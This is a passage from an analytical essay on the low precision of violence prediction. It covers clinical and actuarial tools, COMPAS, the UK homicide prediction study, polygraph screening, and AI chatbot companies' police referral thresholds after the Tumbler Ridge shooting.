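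Rappeport also suggested that people who have endured a long, unpleasant confinement will control themselves to avoid going back. He thought the diagnosis might help too, since a man who knows that his suspicions are a symptom may be less likely to act on them. If either explanation is right, the patients may have been peaceful partly because the state had confined or diagnosed them, and a group that had never been through a secure hospital might have behaved worse. Even so, most of these patients could leave in 1966 without attacking anyone. Rappeport offered both explanations as conjectures, and the Baxstrom data can't separate these effects from the effect of ageing.

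A similar natural experiment took place in Pennsylvania in 1971, when a maximum-security hospital for the criminally insane released 586 patients. A federal court had held, in the *Dixon* case, that their commitments were unconstitutional; the state had not declared them cured. For *The Criminally Insane*, Thornberry and Jacoby followed the patients through hospital records, police records and interviews. They dispute the belief that such patients are extraordinarily violent, and they question the need for maximum-security hospitals, a conclusion Steadman had declined to draw in New York.

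Low rearrest rates don't always come from such clean experiments. The magazine Reason describes research on people committed under a 1995 California law as "sexually violent predators". After about five years in the community, 6.5 per cent had been arrested for an alleged sexual crime. The magazine contrasts this with the 49 per cent of American state prisoners who were arrested again for the same type of offence within five years, but that figure covers all kinds of offences, many of them much more common than sexual crimes. Many sexual crimes also go unreported. Most importantly, if California released the people it considered safest, their behaviour reveals little about the people it kept.

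### Monahan's "one out of three"

In a 1981 monograph that courts and scholars cited for decades, the psychologist John Monahan reviewed the research on clinical predictions of violence. As Mossman recounts, Monahan concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in "no more than one out of three" predictions of violence over several years. The predictions concerned people in institutions who had been violent before and had a diagnosis of mental illness.

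Two years later, in *Barefoot v. Estelle*, the Supreme Court allowed psychiatrists to testify about a convicted murderer's future dangerousness at a hearing on whether to sentence him to death. The majority called Monahan the leading thinker on the subject. Justice Blackmun, who dissented, used Monahan's finding to argue that such testimony is wrong two times out of three. A decade later, in *Heller v. Doe*, the Court said that psychiatric predictions of violence by mentally ill people "are inaccurate".

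Mossman thinks many readers drew the wrong lesson from Monahan's review. One study in the review, by Kozol and colleagues, followed 435 people for five years. Clinicians had judged 49 of them likely to be violent, and only 35 per cent of those 49 were. But 92 per cent of the 386 people they considered safe committed no known violence. Only 11 per cent of the whole group were violent, so those the clinicians judged dangerous were about three times as likely to be violent as the average member of the group.

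Those figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 4. This is useful in a group where one person in nine will be violent, although two thirds of the flags are still wrong. In the example city, where 1 inhabitant in 10,000 will kill this year, a flag with the same ratio would be right about once in 2,300. Monahan's figure of one in three therefore doesn't apply to clinicians' predictions of rarer harms.

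The clinicians' skill also varied widely between studies. Mossman estimated AUCs for four of the long-term studies that Monahan had reviewed, assuming a standard shape for each curve because each study had reported results at only one cut-off. The average was 0.67, which is better than chance, but the values ranged from 0.48 to 0.82. The lowest, from a study by Cocozza and Steadman, is no better than guessing.

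Another problem with counting the clinicians' errors is that Monahan usually treated a recommendation against release as a prediction that the person would be violent. But a doctor might oppose releasing a patient because she thinks he has a one-in-three chance of attacking someone. If a third of such patients do attack someone, her estimate was correct, and the disagreement is about whether that risk is high enough to justify holding them.

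Blackmun's figure is still relevant, because a jury deciding whether to sentence a man to death needs to know how often such a prediction comes true, and an AUC doesn't measure that. The weakness in his argument is that Monahan's figure came from patients in institutions, and the rate among convicted murderers could be higher or lower.

### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Economists can study the effects of detention without a court-ordered mass release, because many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release more of them than others. If the lenient judges' defendants commit more violence, the extra releases are probably the reason.

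Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 1,000 defendants. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 15 commit a violent crime. The lenient judge releases 700, of whom 18 do. The lenient judge releases 100 more people, and three more commit a violent crime. So even without knowing which 100 people they were, we can estimate that releasing one of them adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of a violent crime.

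This calculation assumes that the lenient judge would have released everyone the strict judge released, and that the judges affect later violence only through the decision to detain. If the lenient judge also sent more defendants to drug treatment, the comparison would mix the effects of treatment and release.

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) used this design to study pretrial detention in the United States. According to Pollanen, they found that releasing marginal defendants, those whom some judges would detain and others would release, increased violent crime by about 0.5 percentage points. At that rate, a court would have to detain about 200 such defendants to prevent one violent crime.

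Pollanen uses this result to argue that the records of released defendants don't greatly understate the base rate of violence. But the comparison excludes defendants whom every judge detains, who are probably the most dangerous. Suppose they make up a tenth of all defendants, and 30 per cent of them would be violent if released, compared with 3 per cent of the rest. The base rate for all defendants would then be 5.7 per cent, nearly twice the rate among the rest, and comparing strict and lenient judges would not reveal the difference. His main conclusion would still hold, because existing tools would fall well short of 50 per cent precision even if the base rate were twice the recorded rate.

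Pollanen also argues that defenders of risk tools face a dilemma. If detained defendants are far more dangerous than released ones, judges are already identifying dangerous defendants without a tool. Researchers can observe only released defendants' behaviour, so if a tool can't outperform judges on that group, there is little reason to trust it on detained defendants. The dilemma leaves out the possibility that judges and tools make different mistakes. A judge may notice a threat made in court that isn't in any database, while a tool may find a pattern in old convictions that the judge would miss. A tool could then improve a judge's decisions even if, used alone, it were no more accurate than the judge.

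## Follow-up studies of tools that predict violence

Courts rarely order the release of hundreds of supposedly dangerous people at once, so researchers usually test predictions with a follow-up study. They score a group of people with a risk tool, wait months or years, and use police or hospital records to identify who was violent. Comparing the scores with the outcomes gives the tool's sensitivity, false positive rate and precision in that group. Selective labels are a problem in these studies too.

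A fair test also needs people the tool's developers haven't studied, because a tool usually performs worse on new people. Researchers who score old case files mustn't know which patients later became violent, since that knowledge could influence the scores.

An *actuarial* tool adds up points for facts such as age and previous convictions and converts the total into a probability. With a *structured judgement* tool, a clinician works through a fixed list of risk factors and then rates the person's risk as low, moderate or high.

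### The 2012 benchmark

Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, combined follow-up studies of nine widely used tools of both kinds. They left out the studies in which developers had calibrated the actuarial tools. The remaining 73 samples contained almost 25,000 people from correctional and psychiatric settings in 13 countries, followed for an average of about four years. For 43 of the samples, they had to ask the original researchers for unpublished counts.

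Four of the nine tools predict violence. Fazel and colleagues treated a rating of moderate or high risk as a flag. The violence tools flagged 92 per cent of the people who went on to be violent and 64 per cent of those who didn't. The median base rate was 32 per cent. In a group of 1,000 people with that base rate, the tools would produce these results:

| | Later violent | Not violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
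| Moderate or high risk | 294 | 435 | 729 |
| Low risk | 26 | 245 | 271 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

About 40 per cent of the flags in this table are right, close to the median precision of 41 per cent that Fazel and colleagues found across the samples. This is far better than the 1 per cent in the example city, but most of the difference comes from the base rate. If a hospital flagged patients at random, 32 per cent of its flags would be right. The tools improve on this by only about nine percentage points, and they flag nearly three quarters of the people they assess.

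The base rate was high because the samples came from places where many people had a history of violence or serious mental illness, and because researchers followed them for years. Many studies also counted incidents that appeared in clinical records but never led to a conviction. If only 3 per cent of the people had been violent, tools with the same error rates would have had a precision of about 4 per cent.

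Precision also varied widely between samples, from 27 to 60 per cent in the middle half of them, so a clinician can't assume that 41 per cent applies to her own patients. National Elf Service's *Risk assessment tools do not accurately predict the risk of repeat offending* lists the review's precision figures as 23 per cent for tools that predict sexual offending and 52 per cent for tools that predict any offence. The median base rates were about 17 and 28 per cent respectively.

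When moderate risk counted as a flag, the tools flagged most of the people who became violent, but also many who didn't. When Fazel and colleagues counted only high-risk ratings as flags, the false positive rate fell considerably, but the tools missed many more violent people. They also ran an analysis that left out everyone at moderate risk. The odds of a flag were then about 17 times as high for violent people as for others, compared with 6 times in the main analysis. This shows that people rated high risk were violent more often than people rated low risk, but judges also have to decide the cases of moderate-risk defendants.

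These results are now old, since the search for studies ended in January 2011. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) is based on a search up to November 2022, but it covers only people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals, a much narrower population than in the 2012 review.

### How many people must be detained

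Fazel and colleagues report a median number needed to detain (one divided by the precision) of two for the violence tools. A precision of 41 per cent works out more exactly to 2.4, whereas detaining people at random from a group with a base rate of 32 per cent would give 3.1.

The number of patients who must be detained to prevent one violent act rises quickly as the act gets rarer. Suppose a test flags 70 per cent of patients who will be violent and 30 per cent of the others. In a secure hospital where 20 per cent of patients will be violent, 37 per cent of those flagged will be. In a community clinic where 6 per cent of patients will be violent, the figure is 13 per cent. For an act that only 1 per cent of patients will commit, it falls to about 2 per cent, and the clinic would have to detain 43 people to prevent one from committing the act.

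Buchanan (2008), in *Risk of Violence by Psychiatric Patients*, calculated the number needed to detain for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), an actuarial tool. This is the number of people a hospital using the tool would have to detain to prevent one from being violent. In one validation study, the VRAG had flagged 73 per cent of violent people and 37 per cent of the rest. In an American community survey, 17 per cent of people reported having been violent in the previous year, and at that rate the number needed to detain is 3.5. At a base rate of 10 per cent, Buchanan gives five, although his inputs give 5.6. For assaults that involved a weapon or caused serious injury, he used a rate of 3.6 per cent over six months, from a trial of antipsychotic drugs, which raises the number to 15.

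Better tools can help a great deal with rare harms, provided that they wrongly flag fewer harmless people. Halving the VRAG's false positive rate, for example, would lower the number from 15 to about 8. Buchanan argues that at such low base rates even a substantially better tool would make little difference, but his example is a 20 per cent increase in sensitivity, the kind of improvement that helps least. It would lower the number only to 13.

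A study by Newton and colleagues of violence among patients at a psychiatric hospital in North Carolina is an example of a high AUC with low precision. Their combination of risk factors had an AUC of 0.881. In a letter about the study, Bayes and Large (2013) estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the hospital's patients were violent by the study's definition. At a base rate of 5 per cent, only about a fifth of flagged patients would be violent.

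The number needed to detain leaves out how long each person is detained. In Buchanan's example, a hospital would have to hold 15 people for six months to stop one person from committing serious assaults, a total of seven and a half years of detention. The samples in Fazel's review had an average follow-up of about four years. If that average also holds for the violence studies, detaining 2.4 people for the whole period comes to about ten years. In that case, the smaller number needed to detain involves more detention for each person stopped, although some of those people might have committed several violent acts.

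The calculation also assumes that nobody is violent while in detention. Patients attack nurses and prisoners attack each other, so detention may only change who the victim is. And if prison makes some people more violent afterwards, detention will delay part of the harm rather than prevent it.

### COMPAS and pretrial violence

COMPAS is a commercial risk tool that American courts use widely. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen re-analysed public records on 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS had rated as high risk 39.6 per cent of the defendants who were later arrested for another violent offence and 9.2 per cent of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.3.

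The base rate was 17.3 per cent. Among 1,000 defendants at that rate, COMPAS would flag about 69 of the 173 who will be violent and 76 of the 827 who won't. It would miss more than 100 of the violent defendants. Of those it flagged, 47 per cent would be violent, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

Judges who decide on detention before trial are usually concerned with something rarer, a violent felony within the few months before the case ends. Pollanen projected the precision at the base rates he considers typical of American courts, keeping the likelihood ratio at 4.3:

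| Base rate | Precision | Number needed to detain |
|---|---|---|
| 17.3% (observed) | 47% | 2.1 |
| 5% (projected) | 18% | 5.5 |
| 3% (projected) | 12% | 8.5 |
| 2% (projected) | 8% | 12.5 |

The last three rows are projections, which assume that COMPAS separates defendants who will commit a violent felony from everyone else as well as it separated the broader group in Florida. It might do better if the worst offenders have the most distinctive records, or do worse if a serious attack depends more on chance. A court could also raise the cut-off and flag fewer people with higher precision.

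But studies of tools other than COMPAS also support the general picture. Pollanen cites a review of 19 instruments in which the median AUC for violent reoffending was 0.68. He also cites a statewide evaluation of the Public Safety Assessment, another common American tool, which found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66. He proposes that reports to judges state how often a "high risk" label is right. At a base rate of 3 per cent and a likelihood ratio of 4, the judge would read that about one in nine flagged defendants will be violent.

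### Why heavier policing can make flags less reliable

A tool that counts arrests and convictions measures both what a person did and how closely the police were watching them. As a result, in Pollanen's example of two equally violent groups, the tool's flags were right much less often in the heavily policed group. His general proof assumes that each risk marker is independent of the others.

The gap arises because false positives increase much faster than the average number of markers. Harmless people in the heavily policed group had an average of 3.5 of the ten markers instead of 1.5, 2.3 times as many. But if the markers were independent, their chance of having at least six would be 9.5 per cent instead of 0.14 per cent, nearly 70 times as high. Real markers overlap, so the difference would be smaller, but it would still exist.

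The Florida data have a similar pattern. Black defendants had an average of 3.5 recorded risk factors and white defendants about 2, a ratio of 1.8. Among defendants who committed no further violent offence, COMPAS flagged 14.2 per cent of the black defendants and 4.9 per cent of the white ones, a ratio of 2.9.

This is weak evidence for the role of policing, and Pollanen presents it only as an illustration. If one group had really committed more offences in the past, its members would also have more risk factors and more false positives. A higher false positive rate doesn't establish lower precision, because precision also depends on the group's base rate and on the tool's sensitivity within it. Heavier policing could even make precision look better than it is, because police who watch a neighbourhood closely will arrest more of its residents for violence, and more of the flags will then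 appear correct.

Pollanen also claims that no adjustment of the threshold can recover the information that unequal policing destroys. This is true, but a court could still choose precision over sensitivity. In his example, future offenders each have a 68 per cent chance of showing any given marker. Suppose the ten markers were independent and the court flagged only people who had all ten. At a base rate of 3 per cent, 96 per cent of the people it flagged in the heavily policed group would be future offenders, but it would find only about 2 in every 100 future offenders in that group. Because of unequal policing, the court would have to miss more offenders in the heavily policed group than in the other to be equally sure of the people it flags in each.

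### Machine learning and larger records

Pollanen opposes governments collecting more intrusive data and worries that results like his will encourage it. More data and better algorithms are the obvious response to weak predictions, and several authorities have tried using them to predict rarer harms.

In 2005, Philadelphia's probation and parole department asked researchers at the University of Pennsylvania to forecast murder among the people it supervised. *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes the method they developed. The department's officers had too little time to supervise everyone closely, so it wanted to use the method to direct their time to the people most likely to kill, not to decide who should go back to prison.

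The most detailed recent results come from a Ministry of Justice study, *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025). It covered 274,811 people in England and Wales who had a conviction and a completed risk assessment before 2015. The researchers used only information from before 2015 to predict who would be convicted of serious violence over the next nine years. They defined serious violence as homicide and other non-sexual violence that caused death or serious harm, excluding driving offences.

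Courts convicted 4.5 per cent of the men and 1.9 per cent of the women of such an offence. The ministry chose the long period to make these shares as large as possible, since a model can't be trained well on few cases. The long period also raises precision. The men's rate works out at about 0.5 per cent a year, so a one-year forecast for them would start from a base rate one-ninth as high.

The researchers collected more than 1,500 variables from prison, probation and police records and built models with the 40 most useful. They set aside 15 per cent of the people for a final test, in which 18 per cent of the flagged men and 4.5 per cent of the flagged women were later convicted of serious violence.

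Setchi and colleagues don't give the model's sensitivity, but it can be calculated from their other figures. For the men, precision was 18 per cent and 93.5 per cent of all predictions were correct. The model must therefore have flagged about 31 of every 1,000 men, including 5 or 6 of the 45 whom courts later convicted, and missed about seven in eight of those convicted. Its likelihood ratio was between 4 and 5, about the same as that of COMPAS in Florida, although the two tools predicted different harms at different cut-offs. Predicting that none of the men would be violent would have been correct more often than the model was, 95.5 per cent of the time.

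The figures for women are much less certain. Setchi and colleagues say that flags for women were right roughly 1 time in 15. That is about halfway between the 8.9 per cent of flags that were right among the women used to build the model and the 4.5 per cent, or 1 in 22, among the women set aside for testing. The test group contained only about 3,800 women, of whom about 70 were convicted of serious violence.

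The choice of algorithm made little difference. The ministry compared the models for men by their average precision across all cut-offs, a measure on which guessing would score 0.045. Two machine-learning methods scored 0.139 and 0.140, and logistic regression, a standard, decades-old statistical method, scored 0.137. All of them did better than the ministry's existing tool. The improvement came partly from new information about behaviour in prison. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later.

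Some of the apparent false positives may have been dangerous. Probation officers already supervise the riskiest people more closely, which may have prevented some attacks, and the study counted only violence that led to a conviction. The researchers still doubt that any such model could be perfectly precise, because serious violence depends partly on situations a person may never encounter.

The table below compares these results with the US Army suicide model, which used similar methods on an even rarer outcome.

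| Tool and outcome | Period | Base rate | Precision | People flagged per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence tools, any violence (Fazel and colleagues) | About 4 years | 32% | 41% | 2.4 |
| COMPAS, violent reoffending (Pollanen) | Not stated | 17.3% | 47% | 2.1 |
| Ministry of Justice model, men (Setchi and colleagues) | 9 years | 4.5% | 18% | 5.6 |
| Ministry of Justice model, women (Setchi and colleagues) | 9 years | 1.9% | 4.5% | 22 |
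| US Army model, suicide (Kessler and colleagues) | 1 year | 0.13% | 1.3% | 77 |

A flag from the army model meant that the probability of the outcome was about ten times the base rate, a far larger increase than for any of the violence tools in the table, but the model still had the lowest precision.

### The British homicide prediction project

The ministry's study became controversial before it was published. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, obtained documents about what the ministry then called the Homicide Prediction Project. The Guardian reported on the project in April 2025, by which time it had been renamed "sharing data to improve risk assessment". Statewatch's *Media coverage* page reproduces the article.

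According to Statewatch, Greater Manchester Police agreed to share data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people. The documents also mention health information, which the ministry expected to be highly predictive, and refer to the system's "future operationalisation". Engadget's *UK is going full Minority Report with ‘murder prediction’ research* quotes a ministry spokesperson's reply that the project was for research only and used data on convicted offenders. The published study scored only people with convictions, but that doesn't show how much information about other people the police handed over.

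The extra data added little. Setchi and colleagues had records from two police forces, including dropped charges and incidents that never led to a charge, for only about 8 per cent of the people in the study. Adding these records to the main model didn't improve its predictions. No health variable was among the 100 most useful for men, although psychological problems, including depression, ranked eighth for women. Much of the health information came from offenders' own accounts, so better records might be more predictive, but these results give the ministry little reason to collect such sensitive information for this purpose.

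Setchi and colleagues also checked whether false positive rates differed between ethnic groups, and found no clear difference after controlling for the groups' conviction rates and variables such as age. This is only partly reassuring, because an innocent man in a group with a higher conviction rate could still be more likely to be flagged, and the adjustment would remove that difference from the comparison. Statewatch cites earlier ministry research which found that the ministry's existing tools predicted reoffending less accurately for black offenders than for white ones.

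The 2025 report describes the model as research and doesn't recommend using it immediately. But it recommends adding violence in prison to future tools and suggests that police forces could build their own predictors for people with convictions. The prison and probation service already uses an older statistical tool for serious violence, and its scores inform reports to courts and how officers manage offenders. The research could therefore affect decisions about individuals even if nobody uses this model.

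Exame's *Polícia do Reino Unido desenvolve ferramenta de IA para prever crimes* (2026) relays a Wired report that internal audits of a British police system for predicting who would be involved in crime had found some of its results unreliable, partly because of poor data.

### The case for using the tools anyway

Judges, doctors and probation officers who don't use a tool still have to make decisions about dangerous people, and their own judgement is usually worse. Buchanan concludes that actuarial methods predicted violence better than clinicians did, and Setchi and colleagues cite research from more than 30 countries in support of structured tools. Low precision is therefore a better reason to detain fewer people, whichever method selects them, than to replace a tool with intuition.

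The tools are also better at identifying people who are safe to release. In the table of 1,000 people based on Fazel's review, 26 of the 271 people rated low risk would be violent. If a hospital released 271 people at random, about 87 would be violent. Fazel and colleagues measure this by the *number safely discharged*, which is how many people rated low risk a hospital could release before one was violent, and found a median of ten. They consider the tools reasonably good for guiding treatment but reject using them as the only basis for detention, sentencing or release.

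This advantage shrinks when the harm is rare, because almost no one commits it. In the data used to build the British model, 96.2 per cent of the men it didn't flag avoided a conviction for serious violence, compared with 95.5 per cent of all the men. A tool can have a high success rate among the people it rates as low-risk simply because the base rate is low.

Better ranking is most useful when the number of people who will receive attention is already fixed. Suppose a probation service has 31 places for intensive support for every 1,000 men. If it filled them at random, it would reach one or two of the men who will commit serious violence. With the ministry's model, it would reach five or six. The other 25 or 26 men would receive support they may not have needed, which is a much smaller injustice than needless imprisonment. A follow-up study of the predictor can't show whether the support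 prevents any violence.

A better ranking also has no effect if nobody acts on it. Pollanen cites Stevenson's finding that introducing the Public Safety Assessment barely changed how many defendants courts detained. Pollanen suggests that judges may already sense how little they can learn from a flag.

The Ministry of Justice has since announced a programme to identify children at risk of offending and offer them help early. Key4biz's *UK, l'AI per prevedere e prevenire la criminalità minorile* reports that the programme would combine records from schools, health services, social services and the police. About 33 per cent of children who have spent time in care receive a caution before they turn 18, compared with 4 per cent of other children. If the government flagged every child who had been in care, two thirds of the flags would be false positives. A falsely flagged child may well benefit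 from extra tutoring, but one whom the police start to watch could acquire a record for things that other children do unnoticed.

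## Mass screening for rare threats in practice

Many of the people in the follow-up studies had a conviction or a history of serious mental illness, so the authorities already had some reason to worry about them. Some organisations instead screen everyone they can reach, such as all the staff of a laboratory or all the users of a website. Most people in these groups have given no cause for suspicion, and the base rate is far lower.

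### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The US Department of Energy has used it to look for spies and saboteurs among its staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviews the research on such tests and works through an example in which 10 of 10,000 employees are spies. The example compares two cut-offs and assumes an AUC of 0.90, which is higher than the research justifies expecting from a polygraph.

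| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the sensitive setting, about 200 loyal employees fail for each spy who does, compared with about 20 at the strict setting, but the strict setting misses eight of the ten spies. Switching from strict to sensitive catches six more spies and fails 1,559 more loyal employees, or about 260 for each extra spy caught.

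The strict setting classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but an agency that passed everyone without a test would get 99.9 per cent right. Passing the strict test lowers the probability that an employee is a spy only slightly, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. The council warned that agencies with too much faith in the polygraph might relax their other precautions.

If the agency were looking for a single terrorist among the 10,000, only about 1 in 2,000 failed tests at the sensitive setting would be a true positive. The council didn't estimate how many spies or terrorists worked at the department's laboratories, but presumed the proportion was extremely low.

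A real polygraph would probably do worse than the one in the example. The council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, all of which tested whether people were lying about a specific incident, typically a mock crime. A volunteer who has just pretended to steal something knows what he is hiding and has little to lose. An employee asked whether he has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person may be unsure what counts, and may be nervous even when telling the truth. A spy has a strong reason to learn how to control his responses.

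The council also cites evidence that truthful people may react the way examiners expect liars to react when others believe they are guilty. If so, testing them again would not clear them, because the second test would produce the same error.

Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for patients who screen positive. The council found no such follow-up test for people who fail a polygraph. It recommended that agencies, if they used polygraphs at all, treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further and never as grounds for action against an employee. It accepted that polygraphs might still deter spies or prompt confessions, because those benefits depend on people's belief in the test rather than its accuracy.

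According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department later reduced the number of employees it screened from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007. At the false positive rate of the strict setting, about 78 loyal employees would fail if 20,000 were tested, and about 9 would fail if 2,250 were tested. Far fewer loyal employees would be harmed, but a failed test would be more likely to indicate a spy only if spies were more common among the employees still being screened. They might well be, since a foreign government would most want to recruit people in the most sensitive posts.

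### The Tumbler Ridge account

Companies that run AI chatbots screen much larger groups. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for users who may be planning violence. Automated systems scan what people write and how they behave, and trained staff read the flagged conversations in context. Staff pass the most worrying cases on for deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

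In June 2025, a user in Canada described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. 444.hu's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that an automated system flagged the posts and that about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought the posts might point to real violence and urged managers to tell the Canadian authorities. The managers decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account.

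On 10 February 2026, the user killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that in June 2025 the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. According to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026), the company also defended its high threshold by arguing that too much enforcement can distress young people and their families, for example when police turn up unannounced.

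The reviewers had to judge whether violence was imminent, and they may have been right that it was not, since the attack came eight months later. As with suicide after discharge from hospital, the accuracy of a prediction depends on the period it covers. A prediction in June that this user would not attack anyone within a month would have been correct, but the same prediction for the following year would have missed an attack in which eight people died. Reviewers who follow a rule that requires imminence will therefore miss plans that take months to form, even when they apply the rule well.

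It is also unclear what a referral would have changed. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* (2026) reports that police had already visited the family home several times over mental health concerns, and 444.hu adds that they had temporarily taken guns away. Officers who received the chats might have searched for guns again, or filed the report without acting on it. The ban didn't keep the user off ChatGPT either, because she opened a second account. O'Leary says the company discovered it only after the attack, when her name became public.

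### How OpenAI changed its criteria

In a letter dated 26 February 2026, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referrals with the help of experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before the company will treat violence as a potential and imminent risk. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the June account to the police. She dated the work with these experts to "several months ago", so at least part of the change seems to predate the shooting.

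The written criteria still require an imminent and credible risk, but reviewers can now infer one from less evidence. O'Leary also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds. Lowering those thresholds would send more conversations to the reviewers, who would then probably report more users to the police, even if the written criteria stayed the same.

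In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company may temporarily suspend the account if this happens repeatedly (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Since July, parents who have linked their account to their child's have received an alert if OpenAI closes the child's account over violence. These measures let the company respond to weak evidence without referring users to the police, though they also have drawbacks.

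### More than 200 referrals, with unknown results

To judge a screening programme, outsiders need to know at least how many people it flags, how many of those are followed up, and how many turn out to be real threats. OpenAI has published one related figure: it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, which it said were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the announcement leaves out which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or charges, how the total compares with earlier quarters, and how many users or conversations they came from.

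Even if all 200 referrals were mistakes, the false positive rate for the quarter would be at most about one in a million, because there are at least 200 million users. That is roughly ten thousand times lower than the rate for the example city's predictor over a year. The precision could still be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. It would be 5 per cent if 10 of the 200 people would have attacked someone, and 75 per cent if 150 would have.

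OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim. One, which Rijo summarises, is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Police arrested him because of two months of conversations with ChatGPT in which he allegedly talked about killing his young son and attacking the police. OpenAI had reported him to the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

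The other report is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, which appears to be the one covered in Hindustan Times' *Goldman analyst arrested after telling ChatGPT he wanted to murder ex-girlfriend*. The man told ChatGPT that he would kill the woman by the end of the month, and he had also been sending her threats. Police arrested him in May. He later pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and written threats to kill, and the judge gave him eight years' probation without entering a conviction.

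Neither case can be among the 200, because the third quarter began in July, after the arrest in Florida, and if the farmer's 54 days were continuous, police detained him around 20 June. The cases show that referrals can lead to serious investigations, but we can't judge the typical case from two that the company picked.

They also show how hard it is to decide what counts as a correct referral. The Florida referral succeeded in helping to stop a man who was already threatening a woman, but we can't tell from the plea or the sentence whether he would have killed her.

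The difference matters even more when the words themselves are the crime. According to Asianet Newsable's *‘I’m Going To Shoot Up The Sheriff’s’*, a Florida woman who used Anthropic's chatbot Claude as a diary wrote that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office, and the next day she mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, its reviewers contacted the police, and prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence. She may have meant it, but if she was only venting, a court could still convict her, and a company that measured its accuracy by convictions would count a false positive as a correct prediction.

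Reports of child sexual abuse images, which OpenAI also looks for, are much easier to check. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the main American clearing house for the first half of 2026. A reviewer can look at an image and decide whether the flag was right, but can't tell from a conversation whether its author would have killed someone. Developers can therefore measure the precision of image flags and improve it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in early tests a new classifier found as many abusive images as before while flagging 48 per cent fewer images in total, which makes each flag about twice as likely to be right.

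OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with one on the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing particular figures. For violence, the most useful addition would be what police found when they followed up the referrals, including the cases they closed after finding nothing.

### Why the pressure runs towards more reports

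OpenAI's one known miss led Canadian ministers to summon its staff to Ottawa. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reports that the ministers came away disappointed and that the justice minister threatened new legislation. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

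The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375*, a collection of press reports on the case, covers lawsuits by seven families and a review of OpenAI's procedures by Canada's AI safety institute. In September, British Columbia sued the company in California. In *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, Weichel (2026) reported that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province. The same month, iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026) reported that she had asked the federal government to change the criminal law to hold someone accountable in cases involving AI.

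All this is understandable, because eight people are dead, their families know who killed them, and OpenAI had a record of the killer's account. But when a company reports someone who would never have hurt anybody, two officers might knock on his door, talk to him in front of his parents or his children, and leave. He may never learn who reported him or why. People in his position live in different towns and countries and have no way to find each other, so they are unlikely to form a group, sue together or appear before a parliamentary committee, and no minister will ask the company to explain these reports.

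A manager who has to set the threshold can therefore expect a public scandal if it is too high and very little trouble if it is too low. Even a manager who isn't callous may lower it in response, because she will hear about missed threats far more often than false alarms.

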